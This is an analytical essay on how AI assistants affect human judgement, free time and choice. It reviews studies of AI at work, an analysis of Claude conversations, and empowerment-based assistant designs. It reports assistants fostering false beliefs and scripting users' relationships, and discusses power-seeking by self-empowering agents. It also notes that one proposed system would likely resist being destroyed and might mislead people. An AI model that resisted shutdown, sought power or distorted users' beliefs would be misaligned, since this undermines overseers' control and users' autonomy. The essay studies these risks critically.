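These studies show how agents' choices differ from people's, but nobody in them had to live with those choices. The Facebook users never saw GPT-4o's picks, and the 348 participants didn't have to watch, read or listen to anything. The studies also didn't measure whether a person's preferences change after months of delegation.

A direct test would randomly assign people either to let an agent choose their films for six months or to keep choosing for themselves. Everyone would then choose films unaided from a catalogue they hadn't seen before. If the people who had used an agent chose less varied films, or had more trouble saying what they wanted, that would support Mill's claim that unused judgement weakens. More varied choices would suggest that the agent had helped them explore. Some participants should also watch a few of the films their agent had rejected,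 to check whether it was wrong to reject them.

The test should also let people take decisions back. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) used hypothetical scenarios to learn which tasks people want to keep, and it calls for long-term studies of whether those preferences last once people have used agents. Someone who insists on choosing her own books in January may let an agent choose them by June, either because it chooses well or because she has lost the habit of choosing.

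## Records and surveys of AI use at work and in daily life

Many people already use AI assistants every day. Records of that use give some idea of what happens to the time saved and which judgements people hand over.

### A workday with fewer gaps

From April to December 2025, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied how generative AI changed work at an American technology company with about 200 employees. The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. As described in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), the researchers observed people at work two days a week, followed the company's internal communication channels and conducted more than 40 interviews in engineering, product, design, research and operations. Ye told Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school that they began with no fixed hypothesis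 about whether AI reduces or increases work.

Employees worked faster, took on more kinds of task and worked during more of the day, often without being asked. Much of the extra work filled small gaps, as people prompted AI during lunch, in meetings and while waiting for a file to load. Some sent a "quick last prompt" before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away. Employees filled these gaps themselves, rather than having scheduling software fill them, because AI made it so easy to start something. Work also spread into evenings and early mornings because typing a line to an AI felt more like chatting than working. Some people realized only later that their breaks no longer refreshed them, which fits the suggestion that people are bad at noticing when they lose slack.

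The same employees also tried more things. Product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. Workers described this as "just trying things". A designer who writes her first program this way may find she enjoys it. So people can lose slack and explore more at the same time, at least within their jobs. This exploration also made more work for the engineers, who had to review and finish their colleagues' half-working code.

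People also ran several AI tasks at once and kept checking on them. According to Fortune (2026), a Boston Consulting Group study found that people who used up to three AI tools reported better efficiency, but those who used more reported a sharp drop. Ye noticed that people spoke of momentum and new abilities while they were prompting, but when they looked back over their work as a whole, some felt busier and less able to switch off. One engineer had expected to save time with AI and work less, but concluded, "You just work the same amount or even more."

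Ranganathan and Ye doubt that workers can solve this by regulating themselves. They recommend that companies adopt an "AI practice", meaning norms for when to use AI, when to stop and how far work should expand. For example, a team could pause before a major decision until someone has offered one counterargument and linked the decision to the organization's goals. It could also hold non-urgent notifications until a natural break and set aside time for colleagues to talk. These ideas are sensible, but the researchers have not tested them. They would also do little to restore slack, since most of the pauses include a task and none of the proposals gives workers back the hours that AI saves.

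The study covers one firm and has no comparison group. A technology company that buys AI subscriptions for its staff probably attracts people who like trying new tools, and its employees might have been busier that year even without AI. Ranganathan and Ye also give no figures for the hours employees worked before and after they began using AI. Their study is good evidence of how AI can fill a workday, but it can't show how often this happens.

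### Where the saved hours go

Most workers who use AI say it saves them time. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 31% of those who had used AI at work in the previous week said they would have needed one or two more hours without it, and another 30% said three or more. Only 13% said it had saved no time or had made their work take longer. The Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports a median saving of three hours a week in a European Central Bank survey of 11 countries. These figures don't show whether workers have more free time, because they may spend the hours they save, or more, on tasks they wouldn't otherwise have attempted.

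For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025 about both time and output. People who had used generative AI for work in the previous week said that it had cut their working time by 3.8% on average, though about half reported little or no change. Those who saved more time did not produce more (a correlation of 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly took the saved time as breaks and idle time on the job. Workers who saved more time were also more satisfied with their jobs, even when their output stayed the same.

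Measured leisure rose by only 1.3 percentage points of the time people spent at work, or about half an hour in a 40-hour week, whereas a 3.8% saving would be about an hour and a half. Some of the saved time may have gone elsewhere, or people may have estimated badly. Leisure on the job also provides limited slack, since a clerk who finishes early but has to stay at her desk has little more of it than a worker on call.

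ChatGPT seems to give people more leisure at home, according to *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026). The researchers used browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers predicted adoption from what each household browsed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that had spent more time on sites whose functions a chatbot could replace were more likely to adopt it. The researchers estimate that adoption multiplied leisure browsing by about 4.5 and did not change the time spent on productive tasks, such as job searches and education. They infer that ChatGPT made the productive tasks faster and freed time for leisure.

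There are two reasons to doubt the size of this effect. First, if productive browsing took as long as before, the extra leisure browsing must have replaced something the data didn't cover, such as time on a phone, watching television or outdoors. Second, 2021 browsing was a weak predictor of adoption, with a one-standard-deviation difference raising it by only 2.5 percentage points. The method divides the change in leisure by this small change in adoption, as Levitt's analysis of coin tosses did, so if leisure browsing in the households more likely to adopt had grown just 4% more for an unrelated reason, that alone would produce roughly the whole estimate.

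Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, found that after ChatGPT's release, weekly work time rose by 3.75 hours more in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure to AI than in one at the 25th. Leisure fell, mainly in activities away from screens, such as relaxing, socializing and travelling. The data came from diaries kept between 2004 and 2023, in which about 124,000 Americans outside the technology sector accounted for the previous day in 15-minute intervals. The researchers measured each occupation's exposure by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents.

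The diaries are probably more accurate than people's guesses about time saved, but they don't record who used AI. Blank and colleagues cite a survey from late 2024 in which only 26% of employed Americans had used generative AI at work. Even if half the workers in the exposed occupation had used it in 2023 and nobody in the other had, each user would have had to work an extra 7.5 hours a week to account for the gap. Either something else lengthened the workday in these occupations, or AI affected people who didn't use it. The latter is possible because employers can also use AI to monitor staff. Jiang and colleagues found that, among jobs people could do remotely, hours rose more during the pandemic in those more exposed to AI monitoring.

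The results conflict less if the outcome depends on who keeps the saved time. Suh and Oh suggest that Korean workers could take it as leisure because employers often fix how much they must produce. In the American diaries, the workday grew most where workers had little bargaining power or their employers faced strong competition. This pattern is what one would expect from the essay on slack, and it suggests that saved time becomes slack only when something stops employers from expecting more work.

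Unoptimized space depends on how people spend their leisure as well as how much they have. An extra hour on a video site adds to a household's leisure, but a recommender may be choosing the videos. When people spend less time with friends, they probably lose time that no system was steering. The American studies disagree about whether AI gives people more leisure, but both are consistent with a shift toward leisure on screens.

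### Asking Claude what to do

People can also hand over their judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025, to find out how often an assistant could leave someone "situationally disempowered". They define this as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't authentically one's own, or acting against one's values. Someone can be disempowered in this sense without lacking influence, for example if she effectively carries out a plan that goes against her values.

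In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly convince her that the land is scrub. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above the forest when she otherwise wouldn't. Or it might write a public comment for her that doesn't express her position.

A conversation rarely shows what someone's deeper values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm:

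- Reality distortion potential means that the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, as when Claude confirms that the government is plotting against him.
- Value judgement distortion potential means that the user leaves moral judgements to Claude, for example by asking it whether she is a good person.
- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over actions or decisions that ought to express her values, such as what to write to a partner.

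One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. The most common severe rating was for reality distortion potential, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe ratings for the other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use.

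In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, including the emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Users often accepted a message as written and came straight back for the next one. In another group, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner loved them, and accepted Claude's verdict. Slovic thought people construct their preferences when they face important, unfamiliar choices like these. If he is right, someone who asks for a verdict at every step may miss the chance to work out what she wants from a relationship.

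The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them, for example by ending relationships. In 0.018%, users had taken actions that didn't fit their values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret a message won't go back and tell Claude.

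All these rates are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale that counts "mild" as a match for "moderate". The study also didn't compare Claude's advice with the advice people would otherwise have received. A woman who asks Claude whether she was wrong to shout at her brother might have asked her sister, who would also have given a verdict. And because the researchers looked at each conversation separately, they couldn't tell whether anyone's judgement got weaker over time, as Mill would predict.

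In their account of authentic value judgements, Sharma and colleagues treat values as "something that each person must discover for themselves". That standard is hard to apply if people partly construct their values by talking things over. Regret is then the best available sign that something went wrong, but people may not feel it if the conversation has changed their values.

### What users and preference models reward

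The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had already acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, but users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Approval seems to fall only when people notice the harm, so it is a poor measure of whether an assistant is helping them think for themselves.

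The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift toward those subjects can't fully explain the trend. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating conversations.

If users favor these conversations, training an assistant to please users could make the problem worse. Companies often train assistants with a preference model, a program that predicts which reply people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, such as ones that give a moral verdict instead of helping the user reach her own. For each conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies, and another Claude model marked the disempowering ones.

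The researchers then used best-of-*N* sampling, which takes *N* replies and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. A larger *N* optimizes more strongly for that score. Suppose half of the possible replies are disempowering and *N* = 4. If the model always scored disempowering replies below the others, the sampling would select one only when all four were disempowering, about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If the model always scored them above the others, the sampling would select one 94% of the time, and if its scores were unrelated to disempowerment, 50% of the time.

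Stronger optimization against the real preference model barely changed the share of disempowering replies, much as with the indifferent one. This is better than the users' ratings would suggest, perhaps because Anthropic had trained the model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. But it also means that this kind of training offers little protection, which is one reason some researchers want to train assistants for empowerment directly. The test was rough, since adding a phrase such as "but you know best" sometimes changed how the grading model treated identical advice.

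### What people say they would keep

People may want to hand these things over to AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. For one randomly chosen task from each area, each person rated how much they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

| Area of life | One of its five tasks | Average answer |
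|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Drafting messages and emails | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding films and music to suit one's taste | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Managing subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Work | Applying for jobs | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Planning workouts | 1.95 |
| Creative work | Writing stories or articles | 1.93 |
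| Mental health | Keeping a journal | 1.51 |

Respondents chose complete delegation in 15% of all ratings and no delegation in 16%. For mental health and emotional support, 32% of ratings were for no delegation. The averages cover whole areas, so they don't show how people felt about a single task, such as letting an AI find films for them. The researchers chose not to compare individual tasks because each had fewer than 60 ratings.

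The researchers also asked how worried people would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could fully do the task. Each extra point of worry, on a five-point scale, went with an answer 0.077 points lower on the delegation scale, after adjustment for trust, expected savings and other factors. Someone who was extremely worried would score about 0.3 points lower than someone who was not at all worried. The same difference in trust in the AI would go with a gap of about 1.9 points. People seem to value doing some things themselves, but trust in the AI is much more closely related to what they would delegate.

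In their own words, many people wanted both help and control. One wanted an AI to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. The researchers conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps authority over the important decisions. About 66% of the usable answers asked for help or suggestions and 48% asked the AI to do the task itself (some asked for both). The evidence for bounded autonomy is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because only 9% explicitly kept the right to review, approve or overrule what the AI did. Others may have taken that right for granted. The researchers also asked only people who wanted the AI to do at least some of the task.

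### Wishes and behaviour

In the survey, people said emotional life is what they would least like to hand over to AI, yet in the Claude records, conversations about relationships had the highest rate of disempowerment potential. That rate was about 8%, so most people who discussed their relationships with Claude didn't hand over much. In the survey, 10% of the ratings for mental health and emotional support were for the AI doing everything. A minority of that size could account for all the conversations with disempowerment potential without anyone acting against their stated wishes.

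The survey's grouping of tasks also obscures part of the answer, because it put drafting messages under communication, the area in which people most often wanted to delegate everything. Someone who lets an AI answer her landlord may start using it for messages to her boyfriend without ever deciding to delegate her relationship. The romantic scripts in the Claude records could have started this way, though single conversations can't show whether they did.

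The researchers also didn't ask what people would do with the time they saved. Respondents could say that delegating a task would free them for "higher-value activities", but that might mean learning an instrument or answering more email. The employees in Ranganathan and Ye's study chose to do more work, and many enjoyed each step, but some didn't like the workday that resulted. A survey about one task at a time would miss this, because people can find each small choice worthwhile even if they would have rejected the overall result.

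People's wishes may also follow their habits. Those who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task than those who hadn't. The difference was 0.16 points on the delegation scale, about twice that associated with one point of worry about fulfilment. Using AI may have changed their wishes, or they may have turned to AI because they never liked the task. The survey asked each person only once, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

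## AI assistants designed to keep a person's options open

Many people in the survey on delegation wanted an AI to help them without taking over. Some researchers are trying to train assistants to do this. They teach the assistant to increase a person's influence over what happens next, whatever she turns out to want, rather than to predict what she wants and provide it. They call this influence empowerment.

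### Influence measured in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define empowerment as the most information an agent could send from its actions, through the world around it, to what it later senses. Engineers call such a maximum a channel capacity, and use it to describe how much a telephone line can carry. For a person in a given situation,

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

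where *A* is what she does, *S* is the state of the world afterwards, and the maximum covers every way she could pick her actions. *I* is the mutual information between the two:

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

Here *H*(*S*) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state before seeing what she does, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are calculated with the entropy formula that other researchers apply to people's movements around a city.

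In a fully predictable world, a person's action leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so her empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can bring about. A school leaver who could train for any of eight jobs has 3 bits of empowerment, because 2³ = 8. If four of the training courses close, she has 2 bits. If everything she could do leads to the same result, she has none, as *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) points out.

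Empowerment is lower when chance affects the outcome. A drinks machine with one button for tea and one for coffee gives its user 1 bit of empowerment if it always works. If it serves the wrong drink one time in ten, she has about 0.53 bits, and if it ignores the buttons and picks at random, she has none. The AI in *Free to Optimize* that tops up a woman's earnings to exactly a million dollars likewise leaves her with no empowerment over her final wealth, as long as she would have earned less than that.

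Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment* that the definition covers only potential influence, so the school leaver has 3 bits even if she never considers seven of the jobs. In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues instead use "situational" empowerment to mean having accurate beliefs and acting on one's own values. If the school leaver takes a job that an assistant recommends but that goes against her values, she is disempowered in their sense even though she had 3 bits of empowerment.

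### From robots to people

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a drive that could guide an organism or a robot with no particular task. They noticed that many things creatures seek give them more options. More sugar gives a bacterium more time to reach a better place, and more money lets a person do more. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* explains that in a predictable world, a robot with a drive to keep its options open goes wherever it can reach the most future states within a set number of moves.

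An AI that seeks its own empowerment is worrying, though. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) found in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* that AI agents with more influence over their surroundings tended to perform better at text games, web browsing and tool use. Training an agent to raise its own score could therefore mean training it to seek power. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this risk in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* and follow a different line of work, begun around 2020, in which a robot maximizes a human's empowerment. Most earlier tests of this approach used simple grid worlds and video games.

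An assistant that only widens what a person can do is attractive because it doesn't need to know that person's goals. Carroll and colleagues found a serious problem with every answer they considered to the question of whose tastes an AI should serve. This kind of assistant avoids that question, or at least postpones it. It could suit someone whether she has yet to discover her tastes or has yet to construct them, because either way she may want something next year that nobody can name now.

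### Finishing the predictable part

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often write too much. The programmer accepts a long block of code, then has to find and repair the one wrong assumption in it. Their method, called Empower, trains an assistant to write the obvious part and stop where a real decision begins:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point. The assistant sees only the text before the cut.
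2. Have a language model estimate how likely each of the following words was, given the text before it. (The model actually works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) It doesn't see the problem that the program is supposed to solve.
3. Multiply these probabilities together, one word at a time.
4. Keep the longest stretch for which the product stays above a threshold.
5. Train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

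An ordinary sentence works the same way. Suppose someone writes "I look forward to seeing Anna", the cut falls after "look", and the threshold is 0.5.

| Next word | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| forward | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| to | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| seeing | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| Anna | 0.3 | 0.23 |

The product falls below 0.5 at the fourth word, so the assistant learns to stop after "forward to seeing" and let the writer say whom she wants to see.

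This method is linked to empowerment because a choice can't carry more information about the future than there was uncertainty about the choice. Writing a word that anyone could have predicted therefore gives a person little influence over the rest of the text. But an unpredictable word may not matter much either. For example, whether a programmer names a variable "total" or "sum" is hard to guess and makes almost no difference. The product of the word probabilities can also fall below the threshold without any decision, as it does at the seventh word if every word has a probability of 0.9. The assistant therefore stops where the text becomes uncertain, which is only roughly where the person has a decision to make.

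### Simulated programmers and eighteen real ones

The training data consisted of 4,138 programming problems, each with an attempted solution by Gemma 3, a Google language model. Gemma 3 also simulated the human programmer in the main test, which used 554 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. In each round, the assistant suggested some code, and the simulated programmer accepted or rejected it and added up to ten tokens of its own.

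Assistants trained with Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by 192% on average, compared with assistants trained on stretches of the same programs chosen without regard to predictability. They also did best on a score that rewards correct programs but subtracts points for the text the programmer had to read or write. But a simulated programmer has no tastes to discover and nothing to lose by leaving decisions to someone else, so these results show that the assistant is useful, but not that it protects anyone's judgement.

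In the human study, 18 participants each worked on one of two Python problems. They spent 25 minutes on it alone, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
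| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletions were statistically significant. Most participants (61%) also found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but with so few people this could easily be chance.

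Ellis and colleagues conclude that the assistant "completes the obvious and no more". The figures show that it was less intrusive, but they are weaker evidence that it left the decisions to people. Its suggestions were also about half as long, which might explain why people deleted fewer characters, and people may like an assistant just because it interrupts them less.

The threshold matters here too. In the simulations it was about 0.8, which would have stopped the assistant in the example after "forward to". In the human study, the researchers used about 0.06 because people in a pilot tended to prefer it, and an assistant trained with that threshold would have gone on to write "Anna". If people like an assistant that keeps guessing past the point where they have a decision to make, a company that sets the threshold by popularity may leave them few decisions.

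Having an assistant stop at a choice still has promise. The specialists who analysed data with an AI agent usually accepted whichever method it favoured. With a strict threshold, an assistant would have stopped at a choice between two equally likely methods. Nobody has yet tested whether people who work with such an assistant make more varied choices or judge better afterwards.

### Sharing influence among many people

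Empower serves one person at a keyboard, but many AI systems will affect whole groups. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a target for these systems, derived from a list of principles.

They start by replacing empowerment with a measure of what people can achieve. For each goal a person might have, the system estimates the probability *C* that she would reach it if she tried, with a discount for delay. It then calculates her power as

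log₂ Σ *C*²

summed over all the goals. The exponent can be any number above 1, but Heitzig and Potham consider 2 a natural choice. If the school leaver can be sure of any one of four jobs, she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she has only an even chance at whichever of the four she tries for, each adds 0.25, the sum is 1, and she has 0 bits. Two certain jobs would give her 1 bit, so the formula prefers a few reliable options to more doubtful ones.

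The estimate of *C* depends on how a person would actually behave, including her mistakes and what she doesn't know. This makes it more useful to anyone interested in how people learn. For example, telling a commuter that two stations are close together doesn't expand what she can physically do, but it makes her more likely to arrive on time.

To combine people, the system calculates

−log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξ* × power)

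summed over everyone, where *ξ* sets how strongly it protects those with least. Suppose *ξ* is 1. Two people with 2 bits each give a total of 1. If one of them has 4 bits and the other has none, the total is about −0.09, although they have the same number of bits between them. With *ξ* at 2, taking one person's last bit of choice is a loss that the system can't make up for by giving three others, who also had 1 bit, unlimited power.

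Heitzig and Potham prove that, in simple situations, their system would ask people to confirm some orders, since people make mistakes. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and delay matters little, for instance, it would ask for confirmation once. It would also commit in advance to responding to her actions in known ways, so that she can plan. Yudkowsky's proposal for stable, simple rules is also meant to help people plan.

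These results are theorems about small models, and the broader claims, such as the claim that the system would teach people useful skills, are conjectures. Heitzig and Potham leave testing to later papers. A real system would also need a good model of how people behave and of everything they might want, which is a strong assumption.

### When the person is changing too

Both approaches measure what a person can do, but neither directly measures whether she could come to want something else. An assistant could keep all eight jobs open to the school leaver while gradually convincing her that only nursing is worth considering, and she would still have 3 bits by the original definition.

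Kanwal and Tran address this gap in their framework, Constructive Alignment. They treat a person's preferences and beliefs, like the outside world, as things an AI's actions can change. Preferences come in layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. These layers can conflict, as when a man takes on more work to support his family and then never sees them.

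The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, but only within five limits. One is bounded influence, the cap on changes to her preferences. There are four others:

- Inner coherence limits how much the AI may set the layers against one another.
- Reflective endorsement requires that she doesn't look back on what happened with too much regret.
- Epistemic integrity forbids making her factual beliefs less accurate when her preferences depend on them.
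- Empowerment under uncertainty requires the AI to keep more of her options open when it is less sure what she wants.

This makes empowerment a fallback rather than a constant aim. A tutor who knows that a pupil wants to pass chemistry can concentrate on chemistry, but a tutor who doesn't know the pupil's goals should avoid closing off subjects. Kanwal and Tran add that the AI should protect both a person's options in the outside world and their ability to change their mind.

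The limits also make up for one another's gaps. A feed that gave someone a taste for political arguments might pass the test of reflective endorsement, since she now enjoys them and has no regrets, but the cap on influence could still rule it out. However, a cap strict enough to do so might also stop a recommender from gradually introducing her to opera.

Constructive Alignment has not been tested in experiments. Kanwal and Tran call their mathematics a sketch. They don't give a formula for empowerment under uncertainty, and they suggest several ways to measure conflict between layers without choosing one. Of the three proposals, only Empower is a working system, and its claim is the narrowest.

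### Whose options?

A manager's scheduling assistant could give her more freedom by reserving every good meeting room in case she needs one, but her colleagues would then have less. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example and uses a simple simulation to test how often this happens.

The researchers placed a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each tried to reach target squares. Some assistants learned to maximize the user's empowerment, while others learned to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. Neither kind took the bystander into account. The researchers counted a layout as harmful if the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. They tested 100 layouts for each set of abilities.

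| What the assistant could do | Harmful layouts, maximizing empowerment | Harmful layouts, inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's target and then stood on the target. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box blocking the way, because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user. An assistant moving at random would sometimes have moved the box, so part of the measured harm is a failure to help.

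The comparison between the two objectives favours empowerment more than the paper's title suggests. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did harm in nearly every layout when it pursued the user's goal, perhaps because it treated the bystander as an obstacle, but in about a quarter when it maximized empowerment. Yang and colleagues think the rate was lower because the empowerment calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random, so the assistant had little to gain from stopping the movement. The advantage might disappear with a different calculation.

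They also tested an assistant that maximized the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had harmed the bystander, this one left the bystander with more empowerment than before in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer targets. Heitzig and Potham's formula would go further and favour whoever has the least empowerment. A user who pays for an assistant may not want one that gives up her meeting room.

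Empowerment is also hard to add up across people. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the definition for one agent doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents. What one colleague could do with the meeting room depends on what the others do, so there is no fixed number of options to divide among them.

### When more options do not help

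Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that maximizing empowerment can lead a system to give a person control over things that none of her goals depend on. Suppose a home assistant can offer a tenant either 1,024 wall colours or four jobs. The colours count as 10 bits of empowerment and the jobs as 2, so the assistant offers the colours, even if the tenant doesn't care about the walls.

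Counting goals instead of outcomes helps if the list of goals is sensible. But Heitzig and Potham's principles require every possible state of the world to belong to some goal, and give every goal the same weight. If the list includes each wall colour as a separate goal, the colours again dominate the count. Someone therefore has to decide which differences matter, which is much of what the person was supposed to find out for herself. Millum raised the same objection to Feinberg's idea of an open future.

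Too many options can also make people choose badly. In one of Heitzig and Potham's models, a person picks from a menu of *k* options and is more likely to pick the wrong one when the menu is longer. The best length is about

(*e*^*β* − 1) ÷ (*ζ* − 1)

where *β* is how reliably she chooses and *ζ* is the exponent in the power formula. With both at 2, this gives about six.

| Options on the menu | Chance she picks the one she wants | Power, counting goals | Empowerment |
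|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 50 | 13% | −0.22 bits | 5.64 bits |

Empowerment keeps rising as options are added because it doesn't account for her mistakes in choosing. The goal-based measure peaks at six, which is closer to the number a good shop assistant would show her. But the model assumes she already knows what she wants and only fails to pick it. The buyer who had never heard of lug depth needed to see some boots before she could form a preference. A menu of six could help her, but the choice of those six shapes her taste, and a formula that weights all goals equally doesn't help decide which six to show.

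Keeping options open can also stop a person from pursuing any of them. Training as a nurse takes years that could have gone into surveying, and marrying one person usually means not marrying another. An assistant that valued only the number of open options would discourage both. Heitzig and Potham's system avoids the most severe form of this problem because it counts goals that a person can attain and eventually has to let her attain one. The problem matters most for constructed preferences. A boy may come to love the accordion only after a year of practice, and an assistant that kept suggesting he leave time for the cello might prevent him from coming to love either instrument.

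Empowerment also doesn't make people explore the options it protects, as London's commuters showed. The strike reduced their empowerment, yet some of them learned more from it than from years of free choice. A system that maximized their options would never have closed a station, so it wouldn't have prompted that learning.

### Optimizing for freedom

An assistant that maximizes empowerment is itself an optimizer. If such assistants arranged people's homes, jobs and friendships to keep their options open, little unoptimized space would remain. A person could have high empowerment even if a system had arranged every hour of their day.

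Some steering is compatible with freedom. A town council that builds a library has an aim, but residents can still read what they like or stay away. Whether a system's steering leaves people free depends on how much it has to watch and adjust to reach its target. Empower does little of either. It is optimized during training, on old programs, and the finished assistant has learned to stop early without tracking whether a particular user has become more empowered. Heitzig and Potham's system would keep predicting how everyone around it will behave and adjust its actions accordingly, which resembles what Cohen calls modulation, though with a kinder purpose.

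Strong optimization also has side effects, several of which Heitzig and Potham acknowledge. Their system would usually let people pause it, but it would probably prevent them from destroying it, because people who rely on it would permanently lose power. It might gain more power for itself than it gives to others. It might also lead people to believe false things about one another if that made them cooperate better. Kanwal and Tran's limit on making beliefs less accurate would forbid this whenever people's preferences depended on those beliefs.

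Heitzig and Potham's main safeguard is soft maximization. Their system favours actions with higher scores but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, since the score will almost certainly miss something important about power. They also mention using the score as a floor, so that an AI with another job must not reduce people's power below its starting level. A floor seems better suited to preserving unoptimized space, because a system that has met it has no reason to keep rearranging people's lives. However, Heitzig and Potham warn that a floor may sometimes be impossible to satisfy.

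Better measurement would help too, but no single number looks safe to maximize. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment, goal-based power and how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. In random simulated environments, the three measures agreed on the best situation only about half the time, and the researchers don't claim that any of them is a safe target on its own. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) recommends judging assistants on several measures of whether users can still understand, choose, refuse and correct things. By that standard, an assistant can finish a task to its user's satisfaction and still fail, for example by hiding an important trade-off.

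### The same sandwich every day

Ellis and colleagues expect their method to extend to agents that recognize when a person would predictably take an action and take it for her. In programming, these actions mostly consist of writing routine code, and people don't discover their tastes by writing it. Outside programming, a person's predictable actions are largely her habits, so such an agent would mostly be acting on them for her.

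Suppose a woman buys the same sandwich on 95% of her 220 working days a year. An agent that acts whenever it is at least 90% sure would order the sandwich every day. She would save a few minutes each week and lose the 11 lunches a year when she would have bought something else. Those were her only chances to find a lunch she liked better. Her records would show the same sandwich every day, so the agent would become even more confident.

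Empower uses a version of the measure that makes this problem harder to see. Channel capacity covers everything a person could do, so a free choice among eight lunches counts as 3 bits even for someone who never varies. That is difficult to compute, so Ellis and colleagues use what they call effective empowerment, which depends on what the person tends to do. If she always buys the same sandwich, her choice carries no information and her effective empowerment over lunch is zero, so an agent that takes the choice away doesn't lower her score. Someone who has no alternatives scores the same as someone who hasn't tried them, and many London commuters still hadn't tried theirs the day before the strike.

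The agent's effect also depends on whose behaviour it uses to make predictions. In the experiments with Empower, the model that judged predictability had no information about the individual programmer, so it treated code as obvious if programmers in general would write it. An agent built that way would nudge her toward common choices, as the generic agents did with films and books, while one that learned from her own records would nudge her toward repeating her past choices.

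One reply is that habits can be good, because a person who doesn't have to think about lunch can think about whether to change jobs. Mill's argument for practising judgement is much stronger for jobs than for lunch. Empower also only makes suggestions, and people rejected more than nine in ten of them. The danger is greater with an agent that acts without asking, and greatest for habits that matter, such as how someone spends her Sundays or answers her mother's messages.

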